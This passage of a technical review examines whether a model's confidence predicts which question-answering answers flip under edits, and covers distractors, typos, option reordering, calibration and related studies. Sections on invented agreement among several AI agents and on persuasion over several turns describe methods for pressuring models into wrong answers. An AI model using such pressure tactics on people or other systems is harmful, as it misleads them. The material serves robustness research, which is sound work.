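Confidence therefore probably contains a little information about which SQuAD answers will change. Its accuracy on the HotpotQA questions is weaker evidence, although it exceeds the majority guess by more there. The AUCs, which need no threshold, support a similar conclusion. For a random score, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.083 with 50 sets and 0.035 with 276, so the bridge AUC of 0.659 is 1.9 standard errors above chance and the SQuAD AUC of 0.578 is 2.2 above.

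Luck is very unlikely to explain the best attribution results, since a random score would reach 84% on the yes/no questions less than once in 100,000 tries. But luck could easily account for small differences between methods, because one set out of 50 changes the result by two percentage points. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all predicted 36 of the 50 yes/no labels correctly.

### Labels that point in different directions

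The label $z=1$ means a changed answer in the yes/no setting and an unchanged answer in the other two. If confident answers are more stable, high confidence should predict $z=0$ for yes/no questions and $z=1$ for the rest. Reversing the labels changes an AUC of $a$ to $1-a$, so the bridge result of 0.659 would become 0.341 if $z=1$ meant a changed answer. Anyone who combines the three settings has to align the labels first.

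A predicted change of answer can also indicate either careful reading or a weakness, depending on the type of question. The yes/no edits alter the facts that decide the answer, so a model that reads the passage properly has to change its answer at some point. On bridge questions and SQuAD, the correct answer stays the same, so a model that gave it originally should keep it.

Even on yes/no questions, a changed answer does not prove that the model reasons correctly. Suppose a model says that Walter and Eyharts are both from Germany only when the passages describe both as French. Its answer changes within the set, so under Ye's rule it would count as comparing the two nationalities, even though it gets two of the four versions wrong.

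Another difficulty in reproducing the baseline for span selection is that Ye and colleagues do not state how they combined the start and end probabilities into one number. Multiplying them can rank the same answers differently than the entropy formula does, so the choice could affect the AUC.

### Why a costlier predictor should have to beat confidence

Confidence comes from the same model run that produces the answer, so a method that needs more computation or human work should predict changes better than confidence does, not just better than a majority guess. In related tasks, many such methods have done no better than confidence.

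*Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) studied systems that decline to answer when a confidence score is low. It tested BERT on 17 datasets, comparing the largest softmax probability with several scores that take more computation, including trained calibrators and the average of many runs with random parts of the network switched off. None of these consistently and considerably beat the largest softmax probability, and none matched it on adversarial data. However, the adversarial datasets tested inference between sentences and the detection of duplicate questions, and the study aimed to predict errors, not changed answers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) also found that a simple softmax score was the best method overall for detecting failures in image classification.

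An alternative to using confidence is to make a few small edits to the input and check whether the prediction changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this on image classifiers with edits such as slight rotations, blurring and noise. Their consistency score combined how often the prediction stayed the same with how little the confidence moved. On unedited images, it was worse than the largest softmax probability at detecting errors in every family of models. For one group of networks its AUC was 0.057 lower, and computing it took about 8 to 15 times as long.

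Their explanation starts from the margin before the softmax. Let $\gamma$ be this margin and $\Delta_j$ the change in the score of class $j$ after an edit. For the prediction to change, some other class has to make up the whole margin, so

$$\gamma \le |\Delta_{\text{top}}| + \max_{j \ne \text{top}} |\Delta_j| \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the overall size of the change in the scores. If the two best scores are 5 and 2, an edit that lowers the best by 1 and raises the other by 1 leaves them at 4 and 3, and the prediction stays the same. In the experiments, the edits moved the scores of right and wrong predictions by similar amounts. Most of the changed predictions had small margins to begin with, and the margin was already known without any edits. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, likewise found that typos and missing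 accents in French prompts mostly overturned language models' correct answers where the original margin was small.

The inequality also gives a way to choose a threshold without using the test data. Kalita and Singh edited a separate set of images and recorded the largest value of $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$ for each one. They set the threshold so that about 95% of these values fell at or below it, and predicted that any new image with a larger margin would keep its label. If the new images come from the same source, the chance that an image's margin exceeds the threshold and its label still changes is at most 5%. In 84 runs, the actual rate averaged 0.02% and never exceeded 0.3%. But the rule is conservative and covered only 23.2% of images on average.

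This reasoning is harder to apply to distractors, because they add a candidate answer that the original margin could not reflect. A method that examines which parts of the question the model uses therefore has more opportunity to improve on the confidence baseline.

Confidence also fails when an attack is designed to make the classifier confident. Kalita and Singh altered images slightly, choosing changes that would push the classifier towards a wrong answer, and measured how well each score distinguished altered images from originals. For the smallest alterations, the consistency score had an AUC of 0.83. The largest softmax probability had an AUC of 0.37, which is below chance because the attack had made the classifier more confident. Kalita and Singh measured confidence after the edit, whereas Ye and colleagues measured it before.

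Recent work on language models also compares explanations with a simple baseline. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had one model predict how another would answer a question about a passage, with and without an explanation of the other model's earlier answer about the same passage. Explanations that named the most influential sentence improved the predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, while those that named the most influential word made almost no difference. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools for reading a model's internal activity. None of them helped an AI agent predict the effects of prompt edits better than it could from the transcript alone.

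Karvonen and colleagues also point out that anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt instead of predicting its result. In Ye's SQuAD test, finding out whether the answer changed took four or five extra runs per question, fewer than LIME or SHAP needs to compute its attributions. A prediction saves effort only when the edits are unknown or take a lot of work to write. Ye and colleagues used predictions for a different purpose, to test whether an attribution describes the model accurately enough to predict its behaviour.

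## When does confidence predict a changed answer, and when does it fail?

Confidence predicts changed answers fairly well when an edit disturbs all answers by similar amounts, as typos, paraphrases and reordered options roughly do. It is less reliable when someone writes the edit to mislead the model, because two equally confident answers can then lose very different amounts of support.

### A model with two candidates

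Suppose a model chooses between two candidates, and its answer scores higher than the other by a margin $m$ before the softmax. An edit changes the answer if it lowers this margin by more than $m$.

Suppose also that neutral edits shift the margin by random amounts drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance of a flip is then $\Phi(-m)$, the share of that distribution below $-m$. The answer flips 31% of the time at a margin of 0.5, where the model is 62.2% confident, and 2.3% of the time at a margin of 2, where it is 88.1% confident. These figures are only illustrative, because real edits may shift margins in a different pattern and most questions have more than two possible answers.

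Confidence can fail to predict which answers change when an edit is targeted. If two answers each have a margin of 4, or 98.2% confidence, and a distractor lowers one margin by 5 points and the other by 1, the first answer changes while the second keeps a margin of 3 and a confidence of 95.3%. Their original confidence was identical, so it could not have predicted which one would change. The drops differ because the model used more of the question for one answer than for the other. When a model relies on a shortcut, a distractor that fits the shortcut lowers the margin most.

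Confidence can still carry some information about targeted edits. Suppose the cost of a distractor averages 4 points, with a standard deviation of 2, and is unrelated to the margin:

| Margin | Confidence | Flips under the neutral edit | Flips under the targeted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 31% | 96% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 2.3% | 84% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.003% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.75% | almost never | 16% |

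More confident answers still change less often, but an answer with 98.2% confidence now changes half the time. The differences in confidence that help predict a change lie between 98% and 99.75%, so a rating from 0 to 10 is too coarse to show them.

The ranking fails altogether if the drop in the margin grows in step with the margin itself. In the invented question about the composer from Lindau, the shortcut model's answer led by 6 points, and the distractor also received 6. If the model had given 10 points for the shortcut, the distractor would have received 10 too, so the larger margin would not have protected the answer.

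The number of edits also matters, as in Ye's test with several distractors. With five independent neutral edits, the chance that at least one changes the answer is 84% at a margin of 0.5 and 11% at a margin of 2.

Doubling all of a model's scores raises its confidence but also doubles how much edits shift those scores, so two models can be equally fragile at different levels of confidence. If we knew the largest shift an edit could cause, we could tell whether an edit could change the answer. Smoothing methods, which average predictions over many random edits, are meant to guarantee a limit on that shift.

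### Edits that are not aimed at a particular answer

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, provided early evidence that language models change their answers less when they are confident. They put each question into 12 prompt templates. Some were plain, some gave the model a role, some added emotional encouragement and some specified the form of the answer. To measure sensitivity, they compared every pair of templates:

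$$S = \frac{1}{66}\sum_{i<j} |Y_i - Y_j|$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if the model answered correctly with template $i$ and 0 if it did not, and 66 is the number of pairs. If one template out of 12 produces a wrong answer, 11 pairs disagree and $S$ is 0.17. If three do, 27 pairs disagree and $S$ is 0.41.

Zhuo and colleagues measured sensitivity as how much a model's score on a question varied across 12 prompt templates. They compared it with confidence in three open models on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options. In each model, the questions with the lowest sensitivity had the highest average confidence. They concluded that sensitivity is "essentially a reflection of the model's confidence level", which is more than this comparison can establish. They gave no correlation coefficient, and they averaged confidence over the same 12 templates, whereas a forecast would have to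 use the confidence from one template to predict whether the answer changes with the others. Their sensitivity measure also misses changes from one wrong answer to another, because both score 0.

In their 2026 study of French prompts, Yu and colleagues avoided the averaging problem by using only the margin on the original text. They built 4,200 sets of prompts from seven kinds of task, including reading comprehension, mathematics and rating product reviews. Each set contained an original, a lightly edited version and a heavily edited version that kept all the light edits. The edits removed apostrophes, removed accents or replaced letters with their neighbours on a French keyboard. The heavy edits affected about 5% of words when removing apostrophes, and about 10% when removing accents or adding typos.

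In one example, the task was to divide 30,000 by 10 and then by 10 again. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, kept the correct answer of 300 after light accent removal but switched to another option after heavier removal. Both versions had the same numbers and options.

They tested six open models on 3,360 of the sets and used the rest to fit corrections to the confidence scores. For each model, they sorted the originally correct answers by margin, the difference between the two highest probabilities, and divided them into four equal groups. If margin were unrelated to flips, each group would contain about 25% of the answers that became wrong. Under the heavier edits, the group with the smallest margins contained 63% to 94% of them, depending on the model, and 538 of 668 across all six models.

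Most answers with the smallest margins stayed correct. For Qwen3-32B, about 11% of these answers became wrong, compared with 0.2% of the others. For Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, the figures were about 22% and 4%. A small margin is therefore a reason to check an answer, even though the answer probably won't change.

Some of this pattern may come from differences between the tasks. The models were right on about half of the product reviews but on more than 90% of the reading questions, except for Gemma-3-4B and in one case Qwen3-8B. If a task with small margins also had more flips for some other reason, pooling the tasks would make the margin look like the cause. The grouping also leaves out answers that were initially wrong.

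Sadanandan and Behzadan (April 2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, asked MedGemma, a Google model that reads medical images, 861 yes/no questions about whether chest X-rays showed particular findings. Each question had about five paraphrases. At least one paraphrase flipped the answer on 114 questions (13.2%). Entropy from a single run of the model predicted these flips with an AUC of 0.823.

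With only two possible answers, entropy depends only on the size of the margin, so entropy and margin rank the questions identically. The paraphrases also add no candidate answers beyond yes and no. This setup is close to the two-candidate model, and that may help explain why confidence predicted changed answers so much better here than in Ye's adversarial SQuAD test, where its AUC was 0.578.

The AUC was stable under several checks. It averaged 0.828 over five versions of the model trained with different random choices, and it was 0.821 on 196 X-ray questions from another source. Some paraphrases changed the question so that the correct answer should reverse, for example from "Is X present?" to "Can you rule out X?". With these and other negated versions removed, the AUC was 0.826.

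The same entropy score also detected errors, with an AUC of 0.862. Keeping only the 80% of answers with the lowest entropy reduced the error rate from 8.6% to 3.3% and more than halved the flip rate, to 5.7%. A hospital could use one threshold to screen for both errors and flips, but it would have to send a fifth of the questions to a person.

These figures describe a model that Sadanandan and Behzadan had already trained to answer paraphrases consistently. Before that training, it changed its answer on 74% of the questions, although it was right on 78.7% of them. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and only 28 of the 861 questions had a paraphrase that a clinician reviewed individually. The study covers only yes/no answers about chest X-rays, so the AUC may differ for free-form answers or other kinds of image.

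Reordering a question's options can change a model's answer more often than a typo does, even though the wording stays the same. *Maya a1* (Khan and Logesh, 2026) tested Laya, a small model that scores all the options in one pass instead of writing text, on 951 questions with 3, 5 or 12 options. For the shorter lists, the options were rotated so that each one appeared once in every position. For the lists of 12, six random orders were used. Laya changed its answer on 25.8% of the questions.

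Laya changed its answer on 54% of the questions in the lowest third by average confidence, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the highest. Among the 20% of questions with the highest confidence, it still changed its answer on 2.6%.

As in *ProSA*, the confidence was an average over all the versions, so this does not test whether confidence on the original order predicts a flip. Difficulty also explains part of the pattern. Laya was trained mainly in English, and it flipped on 19.7% of the English questions, compared with 89% of the Tamil and 85% of the Bengali ones, where it was close to guessing. Language models wrote the questions and their correct answers, which makes the accuracy figures less certain, but counting flips does not require knowing the correct answer.

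### The same confidence can mean different flip rates

Confidence can rank one model's answers well without giving the chance that any of them will change. Khan and Logesh trained Laya further on 2,818 examples, shuffling the options each time, and the share of questions that flipped fell to 7.2%. They kept the confidence boundaries from the original model, so the rows below compare questions in the same confidence range:

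| Average confidence | Original model | After training with shuffled options |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest range | 53.9% of 317 | 73.7% of 19 |
| Middle range | 15.8% of 317 | 28.7% of 171 |
| Highest range | 7.6% of 317 | 0.7% of 761 |

The trained model flipped less often than the original overall, but more often at low and middling confidence. Most of its questions had moved into the highest confidence range, leaving mainly difficult ones in the lower ranges. The flip rate in the middle range was 16% before training, and using that figure afterwards would underestimate the rate by almost half. The lowest range contains only 19 questions, so its 73.7% flip rate is imprecise.

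The French experiment shows a similar difference between families of models. Among the correct answers that the heavier edits overturned, the score margin fell by an average of 0.9 to 1.5 points in the three Qwen models and 3.4 to 3.8 in the three Gemma models. A 2-point margin would therefore have survived the average drop in the Qwen models but not in the Gemma models. The Gemma models were also more overconfident on the original prompts, with an ECE of 16% to 24%, compared with 4% to 6% for the Qwen models. We would expect this pattern if Gemma's scores were on a larger scale, which would inflate both its margins and the effects of an edit. The margins could still show which Gemma answers were most fragile.

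An edit can also favour one answer in a predictable way. Khan and Logesh gave Laya lists of 12 options with identical descriptions, so the content gave no basis for choosing between them. The average probability was 18% in the highest-scoring position and 4% in the lowest, a ratio of 4.9, or a difference of about 1.6 points in the scores. If an answer in the highest-scoring position swaps places with its closest rival in the lowest, its score falls by about 1.6 points and the rival's rises by the same amount. The margin then falls by about 3.2 points, enough to overturn a two-candidate answer with 95% confidence. This calculation is rough, since position may have a smaller effect when the options have real content.

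*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), another study of Laya, gives an example of such a flip. It tested decision models on questions about social groups. One passage contrasts a rich and a poor part of a neighbourhood but does not say which group uses drugs, so the correct option is "Can't answer". Laya chose "poor people" with a probability of 0.83 when that option came first, and "rich people" with a probability of 0.84 when the two options were swapped. Its confidence hardly changed because it chose the first option both times.

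They ran this exchange on 12 models across 11 question categories. The share of choices that changed ranged from 0.0% to 72.6%, and for Laya it was between 22% and 33%. One model, Von, never changed its choice, because its design prevents the order of the options from affecting their scores. Low confidence does not predict a flip if the edit cannot change the scores. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also report that confidence was related to instability but not to bias. A confident answer may be less likely to change when the options are reordered, but it can still follow a stereotype.

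A high AUC can be misleading if a model gives nearly the same answer to everything. In the X-ray study, an untrained version of a second model, LLaVA-RAD, answered yes to 89.6% of the questions. Entropy predicted its flips with an AUC of 0.95, higher than for any of the more useful models. The few answers that changed were the ones closest to "no", so they were easy to identify. After training, the model was more useful, but the AUC fell to 0.83. An AUC for flips is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy and the flip rate.

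### Pressure towards a wrong answer

These edits were all neutral. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, instead gave a model a reason to choose a particular wrong answer. They began with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples, an agreement of 1.0. For example, when asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, the model always named Marcelo Viana. They then showed it a conversation in which several other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer, Jacob Palis in this example. Accuracy over the 995 questions fell from 100% to 33.8%.

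An answer with perfect agreement can therefore still change. But the experiment cannot show whether confidence is correlated with answers staying the same, because every question had the same confidence. Using agreement to predict which answers change would give an AUC of exactly 0.5, whatever the true relationship. A test of prediction would also need questions with lower agreement, such as 0.6 or 0.8, whose answers might change even more often.

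The 995 answers may also have differed in ways that 30 samples could not reveal. A model that gives the correct answer with a probability of 0.95 will do so 30 times in a row about 21% of the time, while one that gives it with a probability of 0.9999 will almost always do so. With two candidate answers, the log-probability margins would be about 2.9 and 9.2, yet either case would count as perfect agreement if all 30 samples matched. Xu and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the most likely answer appear more often than its unadjusted probability implies. Token probabilities might have separated some of the fragile answers from the stable ones.

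It is also debatable how far a model should resist when other agents disagree with it. A person can reasonably change their mind about an obscure official if several independent, well-informed people disagree with them. The agents' agreement was invented, but the model had no direct way to detect that. The result is more worrying for systems in which several AI agents discuss a problem, because one shared mistake could override a correct answer that the model would always have given alone.

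### Does the model know the related facts?

Xu and colleagues proposed that an answer is more stable if the model also knows related facts. For example, someone who knows about Marcelo Viana's career has more reason to reject a claim that the correct answer is Jacob Palis than someone who remembers only Viana's name. To measure this related knowledge, they wrote an average of about eight further questions for each fact. Some were yes/no questions about the person or thing in the correct answer, or about what follows from that answer. Others asked the model to pick the correct answer from similar alternatives.

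Their neighbour-consistency score combines the results:

$$S_{\text{NCB}} = \hat{p}_0 \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \hat{p}_i\right)^{1/n}$$

where $\hat{p}_0$ is the share of samples that answer the original question correctly, $\hat{p}_i$ is the same share for related question $i$, and $n$ is the number of related questions. Suppose a model always gets the original question right and gets four related questions right in 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of samples. The product of the four is 0.36, its fourth root is 0.77, and the score is 0.77. If the model never gets one of the related questions right, the score is zero, however well it does on the rest.

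They tested the neighbour-consistency score on questions that four open models had answered with perfect or nearly perfect agreement, so ordinary agreement could not explain the differences. They compared the 35% of questions that scored highest with the 35% that scored lowest. Other agents then either gave the models a wrong answer or discussed true facts about the wrong person or thing. The table shows how much accuracy fell under the smallest amount of this interference.

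| Model | Questions in each group | Low consistency | High consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 233 | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 250 | 28.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 161 | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 215 | 28.3% | 18.7% |

The score therefore showed differences that agreement did not. The contrast was greater at the extremes. The ordinary Qwen3 model's accuracy fell by 51.0% on the 36 questions with the lowest scores and by 12.3% on the 36 with the highest. But questions with high scores were still only partly protected, since accuracy fell by more than a tenth in every high-consistency group in the table.

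The amount of pressure also mattered. When all the other agents gave the same wrong answer, Qwen3's accuracy fell to 62% in the low group and 81% in the high group. When one agent gave the correct answer, accuracy was noticeably higher in both groups. The 62% and 81% are far above the 33.8% from the first experiment, which used the same model and also had unanimous wrong agents, so the size of the effect must depend heavily on the choice of questions or how the agents present their answers.

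Neighbour consistency may partly measure how well known a fact is. Another language model rated the facts' popularity from 1 to 10, and the median was about 7 in the high group and about 4 in the low group. The high group was also easier. A popularity rating might therefore have predicted some of the same changes without eight extra questions. The main comparison also leaves out token probability, so it is unclear how much neighbour consistency would add to a more precise measure of the model's original confidence.

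The score is also less practical than confidence, because computing it requires the correct answers to the original question and all the related ones. These are available in a test, but someone who asks a model a question usually does not know the answer. Measuring whether the replies to the related questions agree with one another would avoid this requirement, though it would be a different score.

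A training experiment in the same paper offers further evidence that stability can vary when accuracy does not. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on 100 facts it did not know. Training on paraphrased questions raised its accuracy to 92.4% when the questions were asked on their own. Further training to give the same answer in many different contexts left that accuracy almost unchanged, at 93.0%. Under pressure from other agents, however, the model got 20.1% right after the paraphrase training and 58.1% after the further training.

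### Persuasion over several turns

Huang, Kwak and An (January 2026) found in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* that initial confidence predicted which answers would change under persuasion. They asked six models 1,236 yes/no questions about general facts, medical research and whether statements were hateful. They then argued for the wrong answer over up to four turns of conversation, using repetition, apparent logic, appeals to credible sources or appeals to emotion. After each turn, they asked the original question again and kept this check out of the rest of the conversation.

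In one version of the experiment, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5. Confidence started high and stayed high when the model kept its answer throughout, but started lower and fell with each turn when the model eventually changed its answer. A drop in confidence during a conversation might therefore give early warning that the answer will change.

This is consistent with Xu's result, because Xu's questions all had the highest possible agreement, whereas the confidence ratings in the persuasion study varied, so a relationship could appear. Answers given with high confidence could still change, and those that eventually did had an average initial rating of 4.2 out of 5. As in the two-candidate model with a targeted edit, confidence can help rank answers by how likely they are to change, even when many of the confident ones do.

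It is uncertain how strongly confidence predicts a changed answer. Huang and colleagues report average confidence over time for answers grouped by the turn on which they changed, but they don't report an AUC. They also removed questions on which GPT-4o was less than 95% confident, to exclude those that were ambiguous from the start. This probably narrowed the range of confidence in the other models too, which would make a relationship harder to detect.

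Models differed greatly in how well they resisted persuasion. The main measure was the share of questions on which four turns of persuasion did not turn a right answer into a wrong one. On the factual questions, without additional tactics, this share was 84.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 4.3% for Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. Larger models were not always more resistant. The average over the three subjects was 49.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 32.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, which is ten times larger. All six models are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so these rates should not be applied to the leading models. But they show that a given level of confidence cannot have the same flip rate in every model.

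Asking models to rate their confidence also lowered their average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. The researchers had expected that stating a rating would make models hold on to their answers, as psychologists have found with people. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by 18.7 percentage points on average. When its instructions also described it as prone to confirmation bias, its resistance on factual questions fell by 49.2 points. Mistral 7B, however, became 36.3 points more resistant on factual questions when no additional tactics were in use.

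Asking a model to rate its confidence in the same conversation may therefore change how likely it is to keep its answer, which is what the rating is supposed to predict. Reading token probabilities avoids this problem because it adds nothing to the conversation. Huang and colleagues already used the probability of the first token to decide whether a model was answering yes or no. They could also have used that probability, measured before the first argument, to predict changed answers, and then compared the results directly with the baseline of Ye and colleagues.

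## What can calibration methods repair?

Calibration methods can make a model's confidence match how often its answers are right. The simplest methods rescale the model's existing score, which keeps the answers in the same, or nearly the same, order of confidence. Rescaling therefore does little or nothing to help predict which answers an edit will change. Better predictions require information that the original score lacks, such as which words the model relied on, and usually some edited examples to learn from.

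### Rescaling a confidence score

Platt scaling turns a score $z$ into a probability with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

For question answering, the fitting works like this:

1. Set aside some questions that the model did not train on and whose answers are known.
2. Run the model on them, recording the score $z$ of each answer and whether the answer was right ($y=1$) or wrong ($y=0$).
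3. Choose the $a$ and $b$ that minimise $-\sum\,[\,y\log q + (1-y)\log(1-q)\,]$, leaving the model itself unchanged.
4. Use the formula with these values on new questions.

With $a=1$ and $b=0$, a score of 3 becomes a confidence of 95.3%. If the fit gives $a=0.5$ and $b=-0.5$, the same score becomes 73.1%.

Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, the temperature $T$, and divides every candidate's score by it before the softmax:

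$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence and one below 1 raises it, but neither changes the model's answers. The fitting steps are the same, except that $T$ minimises the cross-entropy loss on the held-out questions. In the earlier example, the model always has a margin of 3 but is right on only 90% of new questions. The best temperature there is about 1.37, which reduces the margin to 2.2 and the confidence to 90%.

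Guo and colleagues found that this single number was often enough. It cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for their 110-layer image network, and from 8.0% to 4.1% for a network that sorts news articles into 20 topics. A more flexible method, which mixes the scores of all the categories and fits about 10,000 numbers, overfitted the held-out images and raised the image network's ECE to 25.5%. All these methods assume that the held-out examples and the later ones come from the same source, which may not be true of passages with a distractor.

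### Why rescaling does not improve the ranking

Let $c_i$ be the model's confidence in answer $i$, and let $g$ be any strictly increasing function, such as Platt scaling with a positive $a$. Then

$$c_i > c_j \iff g(c_i) > g(c_j).$$

The AUC depends only on such comparisons between pairs of answers, so it is the same before and after. The best accuracy that any threshold can achieve is also the same, because a threshold of $\tau$ on the old scale divides the answers as $g(\tau)$ does on the new one. Platt scaling of the confidence scores in Ye's adversarial SQuAD test would therefore have left the AUC at 0.578 and the accuracy at 58.3%. Lowering every confidence by 0.377 likewise changed neither figure in the invented set of ten answers.

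Xia and colleagues provide a check on real models. They measured the probability that 11 language models gave to their answers on four sets of factual questions, then applied Platt scaling to it. These are averages over the models, with AUC measuring how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones:

| Dataset | ECE before | ECE after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
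| TriviaQA | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Natural Questions | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| PopQA | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The calibration error fell on three datasets and rose slightly on the fourth, while the AUC did not move on any of them.

Some calibration methods are not strictly increasing. Histogram binning, for example, replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, so all the answers in a bin become tied. If a higher-confidence bin has lower accuracy than a lower-confidence one, their order reverses. These changes can slightly raise or lower the AUC.

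Temperature scaling can change the order too, if there are more than two options, because it acts on all the scores and not just on the final confidence. Take two questions with four options each:

| Scores of the four options | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, −18, −18 | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 94.8% | 71.1% |

At a temperature of 1, the close rival in the first question has more probability than the three distant rivals in the second combined. A higher temperature brings all the rivals closer to the top answer, and the three together gain more probability than the one. The order of the two questions by confidence switches at a temperature of about 1.8. This cannot happen with only two options, because confidence then depends only on the margin between them, and dividing every margin by the same number keeps the margins in the same order.

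The new order may be worse for predicting flips. A neutral edit that shifts all the scores by similar amounts is more likely to overturn the first answer, because its rival is only 2 points behind, yet that answer has the higher confidence at a temperature of 2. A very low temperature ranks answers by their margin over the second-best option, and a very high one ranks them by their lead over the average of all the options. Overconfident models need temperatures above 1, which moves the ranking away from the margin. Span selection has a candidate for every word in the passage, so the exception applies there too. On real data, the change in ranking could improve or worsen flip prediction, since the temperature is fitted only to correct answers to unedited questions.

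### Calibrating to survival

A confidence score can also be calibrated to predict whether an answer will stay the same after someone adds a distractor to the passage. If 90 of 100 answers are right but only 50 stay the same, a score calibrated to correctness should average 0.9 and one calibrated to unchanged answers should average 0.5, so the same score can't be calibrated to both.

To calibrate confidence to survival, one edits each held-out passage, runs the model again, and records whether its answer changed. Platt scaling then works as before, with $y=1$ for an unchanged answer. This gives a usable estimate of the chance that an answer will survive, which raw confidence was not meant to provide. But it keeps the answers in the same order, and the estimate holds only for edits like those in the held-out set. The number of edits must also match, since an answer that survives one distractor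 may not survive four.

A calibrator can instead estimate whether the answer to an edited question is correct, using a score computed after the edit. Temperatures can carry over well in this case. Yu and colleagues found that those fitted on clean French prompts also worked on prompts with typos and missing accents. If the original answer was right and the edit preserves the correct answer, the new answer is correct exactly when it matches the original. But this calibrator has access to the edited text, including any distractor, so its task is easier than the one in Ye's test, where every score came from the original passage.

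### Calibrators that use more than confidence

A richer calibrator is a second, usually much smaller, model that predicts whether the first model's answer is right. It can change the ranking of answers because it combines confidence with other features. Researchers have mostly used such calibrators for selective answering, where a system answers only if its score is above a threshold. The share of questions it answers is its coverage. A system that answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 48 right has 60% coverage and 80% accuracy on those it answers.

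Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) showed in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* why confidence alone can be a poor guide when questions come from several sources. They trained BERT on SQuAD and tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and another dataset. At a raw confidence of 0.6, about 80% of its answers were right on SQuAD but only 45% on the other datasets. Rescaling cannot separate these two groups of answers, because they have the same raw confidence.

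Their calibrator was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. It used seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the five highest softmax probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a third dataset, but none from the dataset that supplied the unfamiliar half of the test. The table gives average coverage over 20 combinations of datasets.

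| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Raw confidence, after training BERT on the third dataset too | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Removing passage length from the calibrator's inputs lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%. Length helped partly because typical passage lengths differ between datasets. On test questions that all came from one source, the calibrator was hardly better than raw confidence, so much of its advantage seems to come from recognising unfamiliar kinds of question. This would not help with adversarial SQuAD, where each passage is an ordinary SQuAD passage with one extra sentence.

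Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, gave the calibrator a summary of the text itself. They averaged the question-answering model's internal vectors over all the words of the question and passage, which produced 768 numbers, and added these to features like Kamath's. They also translated the passage into another language and back, ran the model on the resulting paraphrase, and added a second set of 768 numbers. On adversarial SQuAD, the benefit depended on whether the calibrator had trained on edited passages:

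| Features | Training passages | Correct predictions | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath's | Edited | 52.4% | 25.4% |
| Kamath's plus text and paraphrase | Edited | 62.8% | 37.3% |
| Kamath's | Ordinary | 52.4% | 24.7% |
| Kamath's plus text and paraphrase | Ordinary | 54.9% | 27.5% |

A prediction is correct if the calibrator correctly judged whether the model's answer was right. About 800 edited examples helped the calibrator more than 6,000 ordinary ones from six datasets. The extra features alone helped little, because the calibrator also needed examples to learn what a successful distractor looks like.

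Zhang and colleagues also tried a calibrator that received only a BERT summary of the question and passage, not the model's confidence or answer. On a mixture of SQuAD and HotpotQA, it was right 63.5% of the time, compared with 58.2% for raw confidence. It may have succeeded largely by telling the two datasets apart. In a plot of the summaries, the datasets were almost completely separate, but right and wrong answers were much harder to distinguish.

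### Adding explanations

Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, used attributions as features, so that the calibrator could take account of how the model had used the text. They ran LIME on each question and passage, then added up the attributions by type of word:

$$F_v = \sum_{i \,\in\, v} \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the attribution of word $i$ and $v$ is a group such as "proper nouns in the question" or "verbs in the passage". If "Broncos" has an attribution of 0.3 and "Super" and "Bowl" have 0.1 each, the feature for proper nouns in the question is 0.5. In Ye's earlier test, the researchers had decided by hand which words should matter. Here a random forest learned it from 500 edited examples.

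The base model was again RoBERTa, which had an F1 of 68.0 on the edited questions. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether an answer was right, and the F1 on the answers it ranked highest.

| Method | Correct predictions | F1, top 25% | F1, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 62.6% | 72.4 | 72.1 |
| Kamath's features | 63.2% | 81.4 | 75.2 |
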